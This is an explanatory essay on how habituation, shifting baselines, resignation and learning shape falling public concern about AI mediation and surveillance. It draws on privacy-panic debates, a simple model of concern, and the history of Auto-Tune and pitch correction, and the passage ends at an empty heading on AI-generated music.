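# Habituation and shifting baselines in public acceptance of AI mediation

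## What habituation and shifting baselines are, and why they matter for AI policy

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-week experiment with students. At the start, they turned down 87% of the phone apps that asked for dangerous permissions, such as recording from the microphone at any time. By the end, the students whose warnings had looked the same every day turned down only 55%.

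Public reactions to AI mediation may fade in the same way. AI mediation is the use of AI to alter, select or check what passes between a person and other people, media or institutions. Examples are a filter that alters a caller's face during a live video call, a social media feed that selects posts by ranking them, and a police camera that checks the faces of passers-by against a watchlist. The term is broader than the one Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) introduced in *AI-Mediated Communication* for cases where software modifies or writes messages on somebody's behalf. They excluded Facebook's news feed and other ranking systems because they thought a category that included every such algorithm would be too broad to guide research. Feeds and face checks still matter for public acceptance because people encounter them daily and have objected to both.

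Measured concern is the worry or objection that surveys, consultations or complaint counts record. When it falls, people may have stopped minding for good reasons, or for reasons unrelated to whether the practice is harmful.

### Habituation

Habituation is a decline in a person's response to something, caused by repeated exposure rather than new information about it. Dual-process theory, one standard account, holds that the first encounter leaves a mental model, and that the brain automatically compares each later encounter with that model and weakens the response where the two match. If this is right, the response should partly recover after a break, because the model fades, and should also revive when the thing's appearance changes.

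Vance and colleagues tested both predictions. Each weekday, their 102 students installed and ranked three apps from a new category in an app store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. Some apps asked for permission to charge the user's credit card, delete photos, record audio or sell browsing data, and students had instructions not to install those. Refusals fell from 87% to 76% among students who saw a warning whose design kept changing, a much smaller drop than among those who saw a fixed design. Students were also more likely to refuse after a day or more without warnings, though that result is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test.

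Learning from experience can't easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups at the end. Students in both groups had much the same chance to install a few risky apps, see nothing bad happen, and sensibly relax. Learning might explain some of the 11-point fall that remained among students who saw the changing warnings, as might boredom. Outside experiments, there is rarely a comparison group like this one, so habituation is much harder to tell apart from learning.

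Habituation to one thing can also weaken people's response to similar things. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which people who had tuned out ordinary notifications paid less attention to security warnings that resembled them. By analogy, someone who unlocks a phone by face many times a day may react less to a face scanner at a shop door, but this is a guess.

### Shifting baselines

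A shifting baseline is a change in what people treat as normal, so that they judge each new step against a recent state rather than the original one. A person's reference point is the level of intrusion or alteration they compare a new practice with.

In a 1995 paper, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome" among experts. The scientists who worked out acceptable catches knew that fish stocks were shrinking, but each generation took the stocks at the start of its career as normal, and so measured the decline from an already depleted level. Suppose a stock falls by 80% during each of three successive careers. Each scientist can accurately record a loss of 80%, even though the stock ends up at 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of its original size, or less than 1%.

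Baselines can shift between generations or within one lifetime. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, a paper about Scotland, calls the first kind of shift generational amnesia and the second personal amnesia.

The evidence for the generational kind is broad but rough. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive the state of nature. In 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, older people held the higher baseline. The review counted the direction of each difference but not its size, and about 80% of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others in primary industries. Part of the pattern may also arise because a 70-year-old has lived through more change than a 25-year-old and so reports more of it.

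*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) examined baseline shifts that happen within a few years, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States. People commented on weather that was unusual for their county and season, but they no longer remarked on unusual cold once it had come back for more than five years in a row. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, which is far too recent a baseline to reveal a slow change in climate.

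The security specialists Schneier and Raghavan (2024) applied Pauly's idea to online privacy and AI chatbots in *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, which also appeared as *How Online Privacy Is Like Fishing*. Their essay begins with Microsoft catching state-backed hackers using its generative AI tools, which suggested that the company had been spying on its users. Some people objected to the word "spying" on the grounds that everybody expects a cloud company to monitor what its customers do. Schneier and Raghavan treat that objection as a sign that the baseline has shifted. People once ran standalone software on computers they controlled. Always-online software then made monitoring ordinary, and chatbots continue the trend by sending everything a user types to a system that keeps track of it. Each generation gets used to the level of privacy it knew when young. The law may change too, because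 the right to privacy in the United States depends on what people reasonably expect.

Their remedy also comes from fisheries, where scientists now ask what a healthy ecosystem would look like and set catch limits accordingly. Schneier and Raghavan want regulators to do the same for privacy.

The analogy seems right about the mechanism but weaker on the remedy. Scientists can estimate a fish stock, and old records give some idea of its earlier size. Privacy has no agreed unit and no unspoiled original state, so somebody has to argue for a standard. "Expect" can also mean either to predict something or to feel entitled to it. Microsoft's defenders were right that people predict monitoring, but the essay offers no measurements that would show whether people have also stopped feeling entitled to privacy.

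### Six reasons why measured concern can fall

A habituated person may still think a practice is abnormal but react to it less, whereas a person whose reference point has moved thinks it is normal. The two can look identical in a poll or a count of complaints, and at least four other things can produce the same decline in recorded objections.

- Habituation. Students refused risky apps less often as the weeks went by when the warning always looked the same. A regulator has no reason to relax, because nothing about the risk has changed.
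- A moved reference point. Americans stopped remarking on unusual cold after about five years of it. Again there is no reason to relax, since the distance from the original state is as great as before.
- Generational replacement, which is a change in average opinion because people who grew up with a practice replace people who did not. In an Italian study that Soga and Gaston cite, the youngest fishers perceived over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did. Whether this justifies relaxing depends on what the young know.
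- Learning that the harm is small or the benefit large. Someone wary of machine translation finds that it makes messages clearer, a use that Hancock and colleagues describe as widely accepted. This does justify relaxing, provided that what people have learned is true.
- A real repair of the fault. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took enforcement action against the company Serco Leisure for unlawful use of facial recognition, as the ICO notes in *What we have achieved so far on AI and biometrics*. If complaints fell because the unlawful use had stopped, the regulator could relax about that fault, though not about face recognition in general.
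- Resignation, which is putting up with a practice one dislikes because resistance seems useless. The share of Americans resigned to marketers' use of their data rose from 58% in 2015 to 74% in a later survey by the communication scholar Joseph Turow and colleagues, which Reissman describes in *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*. This gives no reason to relax, because the dislike is still there.

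So learning and repair can justify a regulator in relaxing, and in both cases the regulator could examine the evidence about harm directly. The fall in concern is then mostly a reason to check that evidence. The fall is weak evidence by itself, even where people have learned something, because users notice a benefit to themselves more easily than a slow harm or a harm to somebody else.

It is hard to decide how much weight to give public acceptance that comes from generational replacement. It would be strange to dismiss a generation's settled opinion because its grandparents would have disagreed, and many changes in moral opinion that now look like progress came about partly in this way. But the fisheries scientists Pauly described would presumably have recommended smaller catches if they had used the older stocks as their baseline. The answer probably depends on whether younger people know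 what has gone and would still choose the present state.

### Acceptance, use and silence

Acceptance means approving of a practice. People often infer it from the fact that others use a technology or have stopped protesting, but either inference can be wrong.

People often give up personal data without accepting the practice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans resigned to giving up personal data*, an account of an earlier survey by Turow's team, reports that most Americans who exchange data for discounts do so because they believe marketers will take it anyway. Marketers had interpreted the same behaviour as a sensible trade. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) argue that routine corporate practices encourage this sense of helplessness. If so, a company can reduce protest without winning people's approval.

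People can also accept a technology without using it. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 American adults about AI agents with social abilities, from chatbots to robots. Participants supported the existence of such agents for other people far more than they wanted them for themselves.

Moore and colleagues checked whether people who had stopped talking about extreme temperatures had also stopped minding them, by measuring the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Mood stayed worse during extreme spells even after five to ten years of repeated exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on the weather. In the app experiment, students were similarly still concerned about the risky permissions after three weeks, although many were by then installing the apps anyway. In a questionnaire at the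 end, they rated their concern at 6.03 out of 7 on average. The researchers asked only once, so concern may have been even higher at the start.

This affects which measure of public opinion a regulator should rely on for which purpose. Resignation will tend to reduce complaints, since complaining seems pointless, but it may not change survey answers. In the survey that found 74% of Americans were resigned, nearly 80% also thought it urgent for Congress to regulate how companies use personal data.

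### What surveys can track

Most evidence on public opinion about technology comes from repeated cross-sections, surveys that ask the same question of a fresh sample each time. If concern about some practice falls from 60% to 50% over ten years, these surveys cannot distinguish between several explanations. A tenth of the population may have stopped worrying, or a quarter may have stopped while 15% started. It may also be that nobody changed their mind, and less worried young people replaced worried old ones.

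A panel study questions the same people more than once, so it can show how individuals change. But people drop out, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. In the app experiment, 32 of the 134 students who began did not continue beyond the first seven days. A panel that never recruits younger members will also miss generational replacement. Even without these problems, a panel shows that a person changed but not why, so separating habituation from resignation takes further questions or an experiment.

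Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023) reports that the share of American adults concerned about how the government uses their data rose from 64% in 2019 to 71% in 2023. Pew drew the 2023 respondents from a standing panel, but it compares the totals for the two years, so for this purpose the data are a repeated cross-section. Concern rose from 63% to 77% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, but barely changed among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Republican to a Democrat between the two surveys, which may well have mattered more than growing familiarity with data collection.

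### The question for regulators

Governments already use such figures to make decisions about AI mediation. In the British Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, a minister making the case for police face recognition cites a national attitudes survey and is "encouraged by the findings". The Home Office's *Options assessment* for the consultation gives the survey's main result, that two in three people support police use of the technology. The ICO commissioned Revealing Reality's *ICO Biometrics Report* so that future regulation would take account of "societal expectations", and the ICO's *Where we will focus* lists survey findings among the evidence for its priorities. American officials also have polls to consult, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that most American adults hold that view.

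Governments have good reasons to survey the public. People know things about their own lives that a regulator doesn't, and in a democracy their opinion should count for something even when it is poorly informed. But a government can change the answers by what it does before the survey. If familiarity alone raises support for face recognition, a government that expands its use first will tend to get a more favorable result than one that runs the survey first.

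Familiarity is evidently not the only influence on public acceptance of AI. British concern about using AI to decide welfare eligibility rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in 2024/25, according to ICO figures in SCL's *ICO issues AI and biometrics strategy*. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found in a two-wave survey that average acceptance of AI fell in five of seven scenarios, and that the share of answers calling its use "not acceptable at all" rose from about 24% to 30%. If familiarity can shift polls and public expectations, the question for regulators is what these measure, and how much of any rise or fall reflects something the public has learned about AI.

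## Two accounts of why outrage fades

Two groups of writers have tried to explain in general why objections to new technologies fade, and they draw nearly opposite lessons for regulators. In a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn argue that people stop objecting when they discover that the harm they feared isn't coming. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog, the philosopher Evan Selinger and the computer scientist Johanna Gunawan argue instead that people get used to the harm.

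### The privacy panic cycle

ITIF published Castro and McQuinn's report, *The Privacy Panic Cycle*, in September 2015. They offered their curve as a companion to the "hype cycle", the research firm Gartner's account of how excitement about a new product swells and then collapses. Fear, they argued, follows a similar path. ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015) sets out four stages:

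1. Trusting Beginnings. Few people have the technology and few worry about it. This ends at the "point of panic", when privacy advocates raise the alarm.
2. Rising Panic. Journalists, politicians and others spread the advocates' claims until fear peaks at the "height of hysteria".
3. Deflating Fears. People come to understand the technology and its benefits, and fear declines to the "point of practicality".
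4. Moving On. The great majority no longer believe the advocates, who start again with something newer.

The historical cases are the portable Kodak camera of 1888, the transistor, and radio-frequency identification (RFID), the wireless tags now found in passports, travel cards and shop goods. In 2015 Castro and McQuinn thought that drones, connected cars, behavioral advertising and face recognition were still going through the cycle. They also thought that panics did harm by putting consumers off useful products and helping to delay smart meters and electronic identification in the United States.

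At the launch, Castro illustrated the RFID case with a chart of the number of articles on RFID and privacy in each two-year period from 2000 to 2015. Article counts are a weak measure of concern, since editors can lose interest in a subject while their readers still care about it. They also can't show why coverage declined, and for RFID the reasons are unclear.

Frith, in *Radio-Frequency Identification*, describes how protest against RFID tags faded. In 2003, protests ended a trial of the tags by the clothing company Benetton. Walmart gave up a "smart shelf" that photographed shoppers as they picked up a product. At least four American states banned the compulsory implanting of RFID chips in people. Web searches for RFID peaked around 2007, when shops had barely begun to use the tags. Tagging individual items had caused the boycotts, but when shops later did it on a large scale, hardly anybody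 protested.

Frith suggests two possible reasons why outrage over RFID tags in shops faded. The data from a tag may look quaint beside the profiles that companies now assemble from phones, browsing and card purchases. Or the protests may have scared companies into better privacy practices, which might explain why RFID in shops went ten years without a major scandal. The first would mean that people's reference point moved, and the second that companies fixed the problem. Frith thinks it is impossible to know which is right, but neither explanation involves people finding out that their original fears were groundless.

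Henwood (2015) made a similar objection within weeks of the report in *Panic in Privacy City*, a blog post from New Zealand's privacy regulator. Henwood accepted the general shape of the curve but argued that Castro and McQuinn had ignored the effects of the warnings. Designers and lawmakers learn from each scare where the dangers are, so later products are safer. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm will always look like a false alarm afterwards.

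### Polls, harm and ITIF's donors

A slide in Castro (2015), *The Sky is Not Falling*, headed "Poll Numbers Should Not Drive Policymaking", showed a figure that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had cited: 87% of consumers were concerned about the data that smart devices collect. According to ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015), Castro told the audience that such fears rarely come true, and that policymakers should act on clear harm to privacy and leave hypothetical harm alone.

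The report seems right that a high number in a poll doesn't establish that anyone has been or will be hurt. But its advice depends on recognizing clear harm, and it gives no test for that. Adam Thierer, a researcher at George Mason University who spoke at the launch and largely agrees with Castro and McQuinn, made this criticism in Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015). Thierer thought that some privacy harm must be serious enough to justify alarm, and that the report avoided saying what it would be. Without an answer, it is hard to check the central claim that the harms did not materialize. Someone who thinks that constant tracking is itself a harm will say that many of those harms did occur.

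All the speakers at the launch also wanted more care over government uses of technology than over commercial ones, a distinction missing from the curve. Morgan Reed of the App Association worried that a government might use the report to justify its own violations of privacy. Police face recognition is a government use.

ITIF later claimed support from a 2016 Pew Research Center survey. ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* points out that Americans were more comfortable with long-established practices, such as workplace cameras and loyalty cards, than with new ones, such as smart thermostats and insurers' monitoring of drivers. One problem with this comparison is that it includes only the older technologies that survived. The survey did not ask about Walmart's smart shelf, for example, because protesters had got rid of it.

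ITIF also compared surveys from different years. In 2005, 15% of people agreed with employers using cameras to watch for staff theft, and in 2016, 54% found this acceptable. In 2004, 52% worried about how much information supermarkets collected, while in 2016 only 32% rejected loyalty cards that exchanged data for savings. The loyalty-card figures don't show much, since a shopper can worry about the data and still want the discount. ITIF admits that the surveys used different methods. The change on cameras is still large enough to be interesting, but it would fit Hartzog's account just as well.

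ITIF describes itself as nonpartisan, but technology companies pay for part of its work. ITIF's *Our Supporters* names the donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The list is recent and doesn't show who was paying in 2015. This funding is a reason to check ITIF's history with some care, though the argument could still be sound.

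### Why research starts again with each technology

The psychologist Amy Orben describes a very similar cycle in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), but does not conclude that people should calm down. The paper opens with Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who studied hundreds of children and concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Many parents today would rather their children listened to a radio play than used their phones. Comic books, television, video games and social media each provoked almost the same fears in turn.

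Orben's four stages are mostly about politicians and researchers. First, people worry about a new technology, often because they assume that technology drives social change and that they can do little to steer it. Politicians then take up the worry, which wins them attention, and leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the previous technology, so they start with crude questions, such as whether smartphones make children in general depressed. Over the years they move on to better questions about which children are affected, by what content, and whether depression also changes how children use their phones. But a newer technology arrives before they have produced much that policymakers can use, the worry and the funding move to it, and the work begins again.

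Orben's account does not imply that the fears were false. She doubts many of the sweeping claims, including that a technology affects all children in the same way, but her complaint is that good evidence arrives too late to guide policy. She cites David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects are visible, society has adapted to it so thoroughly that controlling it is slow and expensive. Regulators who wait for proof may therefore be unable to act on it.

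Orben suggests that measured concern can also fall because people start worrying about a newer technology instead. In the cases she reviews, this happened without evidence ever settling their worries about the old one. Complaints about radio could therefore disappear without anyone having learned that radio was harmless, or even having got used to it.

### Nicks and chops

In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan share Schneier and Raghavan's worry that American privacy law weakens as people come to expect less privacy. They argue that the law ends up permitting whatever people can be brought to tolerate.

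They divide encroachments on privacy into two kinds. A "nick" is a use of technology that makes information about people more widely known or used but carries little risk of immediate harm. A "chop" carries a risk that is significant, immediate and unreasonable. Glasses with a built-in camera are a nick, and so is a grocery store's use of facial recognition to identify customers. Using the face-search website PimEyes to stalk a stranger is a chop. Nicks usually do less than chops to make surveillance cheap, violate fewer norms, give the watcher less power and have a smaller overall impact.

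The law sometimes addresses large privacy intrusions ("chops") but mostly leaves small ones ("nicks") alone. Hartzog and colleagues argue that this is because the law requires a definite harm, treats consent as settling the matter, and examines each act separately. One store that uses facial recognition adds little to anyone's risk. Life would feel oppressive if every building used it, but a court might not find a violation at any single step along the way.

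Nicks and chops reinforce each other. Once many nicks have accustomed people to being watched, a company can make a chop that would earlier have caused an outcry. That chop becomes the new baseline, and after more nicks the next one meets even less resistance. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a school that moves from fitness trackers in gym class to monitoring pupils' brain activity for attention, and then to full brain scans that feed a teaching system, with each stage justified by better test scores.

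The theory relies on three psychological processes. "Unexceptional habituation" occurs when surveillance is so common that people take it for granted and stop thinking critically about it. The term covers both a weaker response and a shifted reference point. "Favorably disposed normalization" goes further, in that people come to regard a practice as acceptable or even good because it is routine. Hartzog and colleagues base this partly on experiments about repetition and about how people judge what is normal.

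Rationalization begins with a conflict between a person's values and their behavior. Someone who dislikes Facebook's data collection but keeps using it for lack of a good alternative can relieve the discomfort by deciding that privacy is already gone, or that the service is worth the loss of privacy. Resignation could then turn into something that looks like acceptance, and the person might sincerely tell a pollster that they approve.

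*Normalizing Surveillance* (Selinger and Rhee, 2021), which introduced the two normalization terms, argues fairly confidently that findings in moral psychology support the idea that widespread surveillance usually wins people over. In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog and colleagues are more cautious about favorably disposed normalization. They write that "questions remain about whether this dynamic exists", how common it is, and how far it carries over from one setting to another. They say that the ideal studies would be longitudinal, and that these will take time. They also grant that people who seem indifferent may only be resigned.

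They don't think lawmakers should wait for the studies, because by then normalization may have gone too far. That is a reasonable argument for precaution, especially if Collingridge was right. But their prediction that people are "on track to tolerate everything" is much stronger than an unproven mechanism can support. The RFID protests are a counterexample, at least for a time, and so is the rise in British concern about AI in welfare decisions. They also mention current pushback against license plate readers, although they expect it to fail.

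Microsoft, one of ITIF's donors, also helped to fund *Privacy Nicks*, so it has supported both sides of this dispute.

### The dispute moves to AI

Both sides have since applied their arguments to AI. Grady and Castro (2023) renamed the pattern the "Tech Panic Cycle" in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a paper from ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. They compared generative AI with printed books, recorded sound and films, and thought panic about AI was rising. They advised policymakers to pause any new law aimed directly at generative AI until the hysteria had passed.

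Some of the old fears that Grady and Castro collect were absurd. In 1927 a physician at the University of Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. But their account of recorded music doesn't entirely support the lesson that fears fade because people find them groundless. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians, which feared that records would put its members out of work, banned them from recording. It agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro date the fading of fear from that settlement, which met part of the musicians' complaint rather than showing it was unfounded.

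In *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, Hartzog (2024) describes a "technology normalization cycle" for AI tools. A company announces something many people find creepy, such as face recognition in airports, emotion recognition in job interviews or chatbot therapists. Critics protest, the company reassures them, and people feel uneasy when they first encounter the tool. The company carries on until most people have given in, then announces something more invasive. The two "truths" of the title are that industry will take all the data it can and that people will get used to it. The "lie" is that companies do this for the public's benefit.

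Hartzog answers the charge of moral panic by arguing that people may stop objecting to a practice, or even come to want it, while it continues to harm them. People also get used to a tool largely without noticing, so the public never properly deliberates about it before it becomes entrenched. Hartzog concedes that some technologies turn out well, and that people now love several features they once found creepy, including caller ID and spoken driving directions.

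That concession leaves both sides agreeing that some fears prove groundless and others don't. They still disagree about how often each happens, and what to do before anyone knows which kind a fear is. Grady and Castro would wait until the fear has gone. By then, if Hartzog is right, the public will have little wish to regulate and the technology will be hard to remove. But acting early can deprive people of something they would come to like, as a ban on caller ID in 1990 would have done.

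Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (May 2026) described a backlash against AI that was still growing. Neither cycle has a timetable, so this doesn't refute either of them, but it does show how little they predict. ITIF can place the technology in the second stage if concern is rising and in the third if it is falling. Hartzog can likewise reply that people haven't got used to AI yet.

### Why a falling curve cannot decide between them

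Both accounts predict that concern will eventually fall, but they differ on whether harm also falls or ever existed. ITIF explains the decline as people correcting a mistake, while Hartzog and colleagues think the intrusion remained and people stopped reacting to it. A poll would show the same decline in concern in either case.

A simple model makes the difficulty clearer. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of anything. Let *x* be how intrusive a practice is in a given period, and let *R* be people's reference point. Concern, *C*, is the gap between them:

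*C* = *x* − *R*

Between one period and the next, the reference point moves toward the current level of intrusion by a share *a* of the gap:

next period's *R* = *R* + *a* × (*x* − *R*)

Suppose *a* is 0.5, so people adjust by half the gap each period, and *R* starts at 0. A company introduces a practice with an intrusion of 10 all at once. Concern is 10 in the first period. The reference point then moves to 5, which leaves concern at 5, and then to 7.5, which leaves it at 2.5. Concern keeps halving even though the intrusion stays at 10.

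Now suppose the company reaches 10 in ten steps of 1. Concern is 1 in the first period. The reference point then moves to 0.5 as intrusion rises to 2, so concern is 1.5 in the second period, and it is 1.75 in the third. Concern approaches 2 but never exceeds it, because if it were 2, people would adjust by 1 each period, as much as each new step adds. In general, the ceiling is the size of the step divided by *a*.

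If people protest only when concern is above 3, the jump causes protest for two periods and the steps never cause any, even though both end at 10. This is a simple example of the theory of nicks. Total concern over all periods is 20 on either path, but the steps spread it thinly enough to stay below the threshold.

The result depends heavily on how fast people adapt. If *a* is 0.2, the ceiling for steps of 1 rises to 5, and protest begins in the fifth period. The missing longitudinal studies of surveillance would have to estimate this speed.

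The model supports only part of the claim that nicks prepare the way for chops. Suppose people have fully adjusted to the ten steps, and the company then jumps from 10 to 15. Concern is 5, far less than the 15 that a direct jump from 0 would have caused, but the same as a jump from 0 to 5 would have caused. So the earlier nicks make people react less to the level the company reaches, but not to a further increase of the same size. For that, something else has to change, such as people's belief that resistance is worthwhile.

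ITIF's explanation can produce the same curve. Suppose the reference point never moves, and people are concerned only because they expect a harm of 10 when the true harm is 0. If experience corrects half of their remaining error each period, concern is again 10, then 5, then 2.5. A pollster would get identical answers from people who had learned the truth and people who had merely adapted. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to measure the harm itself, or find people who know what happened but haven't lived with the practice. These newcomers should be calm if the others calmed down because of what they learned, and alarmed if the others merely adapted.

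Experience can also reveal harm that people did not expect. Someone may hear of a friend whom a face check wrongly stopped, for example. Let *L* be the concern that comes from harm learned in this way, so that *C* = *x* − *R* + *L*. Suppose *L* starts at 0 and grows by 0.5 each period, with *a* at 0.5 again. It couldn't grow forever, but over seven periods the results are:

| Period | Jump, nothing learned | Steps, nothing learned | Jump, harm learned | Steps, harm learned |
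|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 3.50 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.88 | 2.75 | 3.38 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 3.94 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 1.97 | 2.81 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 1.98 | 3.16 | 4.98 |

With steps, concern now rises in every period and passes the protest threshold in the fourth, even though people keep growing more familiar with the practice. After a jump, concern falls until the fifth period and then rises, and protest resumes in the seventh. A regulator who took a poll in the fifth period would see what looked like the end of a panic.

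## Case histories: autotune and photo retouching

Auto-Tune software corrects a singer's pitch, and photo retouching alters a person's appearance. Both make their changes before the public hears or sees the person, often without leaving a trace. Both drew protests that faded in some settings and lasted in others. Neither began as AI, but they are close precedents for AI mediation, and their histories are long enough to compare with the two theories of why outrage fades.

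### How pitch correction works

The company Antares released Auto-Tune in 1997. Hildebrand, in *Pitch detection and intonation correction apparatus and method*, the inventor's patent, explains how it works.

The software first detects the pitch. A sung note is a sound wave that repeats, usually hundreds of times a second, and the shorter each cycle, the higher the note. The software continuously compares each cycle with the one before, which lets it work out the cycle's length almost at once. It then chooses a target, usually the nearest note in a scale the user has picked. It runs through the recorded wave slightly faster or slower to reach that note, and occasionally repeats or skips a whole cycle to preserve the original timing.

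A singer aiming for the A above middle C, which has 440 cycles a second, might reach only 430. In a recording with 44,100 samples a second, each cycle of the sung note lasts about 102.6 samples, while a cycle of a true A lasts about 100.2. The ratio is 1.023, so the software reads through the samples 2.3% faster to raise the note to an A.

The user also sets how quickly the pitch moves to its target. Hildebrand warned that an instant move is objectionable on a voice, because real voices don't change pitch instantly, so he included a smoothing control. Recent versions measure the speed in milliseconds. Universal Audio's *Auto-Tune Realtime Advanced Manual* recommends 10 to 50 for natural-sounding correction and zero for the "Auto-Tune Effect".

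Listeners usually don't notice autotune at slow settings because it preserves much of a singer's natural slide into a note and slight waver around it. The software gently pulls the note into tune, so the result sounds like a good take. At a setting of zero, it removes this movement altogether, turning a slide between two notes into a series of separate pitches that a human voice can't produce.

### From "Believe" to "Death of Auto-Tune"

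Studios quickly adopted hidden pitch correction because it cut days of work on a vocal to hours. Hildebrand says in Red Bull Music Academy's *Instrumental Instruments* (2017) that once two or three studios had the software, the others needed it too. Competition between studios was enough to spread it, whatever listeners might have thought.

Audible Auto-Tune became famous with Cher's "Believe" in 1998. The producer Mark Taylor told Sillitoe (1999), in *Recording Cher's 'Believe'*, that he had been nervous about playing Cher the result because it was "basically" the destruction of her voice, but she loved it. Taylor said he had made the sound with a vocoder pedal, but according to a later editor's note on the article, it came from Auto-Tune and the producers had apparently wanted to protect a trade secret. By early 1999 the single had spent seven weeks at the top of the British charts and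 sold 1.5 million copies. Evidently many people liked the sound without needing time to get used to it.

The rapper and singer T-Pain made the effect his trademark from 2005, and other performers copied it. The best-known protests came in 2009, more than ten years after "Believe". At that year's Grammy Awards, the rock band Death Cab for Cutie wore blue ribbons to protest "Auto-Tuner abuse" (MTV, *Death Cab For Cutie Raise Awareness About Auto-Tune Abuse*). The ribbons were partly a joke, but the bassist, Nick Harmer, worried that future musicians would never practice if a computer could do the work. That June, Jay-Z released "D.O.A. (Death of Auto-Tune)".

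Neither protest rejected the software outright. Death Cab's singer, Ben Gibbard, thought a little use was fine. Jay-Z exempted T-Pain, Lil Wayne and Kanye West, who he thought used the effect artistically, but complained that every single on the radio now had it, according to MTV's *Jay-Z's Anti-Auto-Tune Song Is Embraced By T-Pain But Not Others*. These complaints are mostly about how much the effect was used, so a first encounter could not have provoked them. Repetition can make people tire of something as well as get used to it. ITIF's and Hartzog's cycles both put the alarm early, but irritation with Auto-Tune came after the hits.

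Musicians with reputations at stake also argued among themselves. DJ Webstar, who had made a hit with Auto-Tune, and the rapper Jim Jones both mocked Jay-Z for being old. T-Pain joined Jay-Z on stage in apparent solidarity but, according to Complex (2026), said he had taken Jay-Z's song personally. The singer Usher had told T-Pain that he had ruined music for "real singers", a remark quoted in RPTU's *The Musical Innovation Autotune Earned Rapper T-Pain Fame & Hate*.

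The protests did not reduce the use of Auto-Tune. The Ringer's *Before ‘Lemonade,’ Before Fatherhood* (2019) points out that its use had not yet peaked in 2009. During the 2010s, rappers such as Future, Travis Scott and Young Thug made it central to trap, a style of hip-hop from the American South. Many trap performers now record with the effect running, hear their altered voices in headphones, and adjust their singing in response, much as a guitarist responds to the sound of an amplifier. Habituation therefore can't fully explain why the complaints faded. Performers also found a new use for the software, and some listeners who had considered it a gimmick may have come to accept it as an instrument.

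### What listeners accepted

In *A Brief History of Auto-Tune*, Marshall (2014) describes a band with a rough, garage-rock reputation that complained its vocals sounded "way too good" after an engineer had tuned them. The engineer tuned them again, more loosely, and in places pushed the singer's original notes further out of tune. When Marshall asked why he hadn't just left the recording alone, the engineer said he couldn't in good conscience release an untuned vocal.

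The reference point had shifted, at least among engineers, and an untreated voice now needed a justification. Marshall cites a magazine editor's rough estimate that by 2010 about 99% of recorded music used pitch correction, and nobody in the trade seems to doubt that the practice is nearly universal. Marshall thinks listeners have also absorbed the same assumptions about how a voice should sound.

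Whether listeners approve of it is much less clear. The musicologist Catherine Provenzano began interviewing pop producers and engineers in 2014, when Auto-Tune had a bad reputation. In *Melodyne's Nature*, published in Musicology Now, she describes how engineers had quietly turned to a rival program, Melodyne, which they considered more natural, meaning less conspicuous. Few people outside the business had heard of Melodyne, and it attracted little criticism, although it did much the same job. Provenzano also found that talk of Auto-Tune as cheating was almost always about women, and that Americans had come to hear the audible effect as a "Black" sound, so some of the hostility evidently depended on the singer's gender or race.

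Complaints about a practice can therefore fall because it becomes harder to detect, a possibility not covered by the six reasons for falling concern set out earlier. In the simple model, where concern is the gap between an intrusion and people's reference point, hidden correction keeps the perceived intrusion close to zero, so people can stay calm without adapting or learning anything.

The little data available suggests that listeners still have some objection to autotune. Killen, Errichetti and colleagues (2019), in *People Prefer Auto Tuned Songs, but Only When They Are Unaware*, found that people preferred a corrected version of a song to the original, but only if they didn't know about the correction. This is weak evidence, because the work is a conference poster whose abstract gives no sample size or effect size. Participants may also have felt that they ought to prefer the uncorrected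 version once they knew which it was. Even so, the finding is a reason not to treat the success of tuned records as approval of tuning.

Many listeners recognize the audible autotune effect and enjoy it, and in trap they expect it. Hidden pitch correction is far more common, but most listeners have never had occasion to accept or reject it.

### AI-generated music in 2025 and 2026

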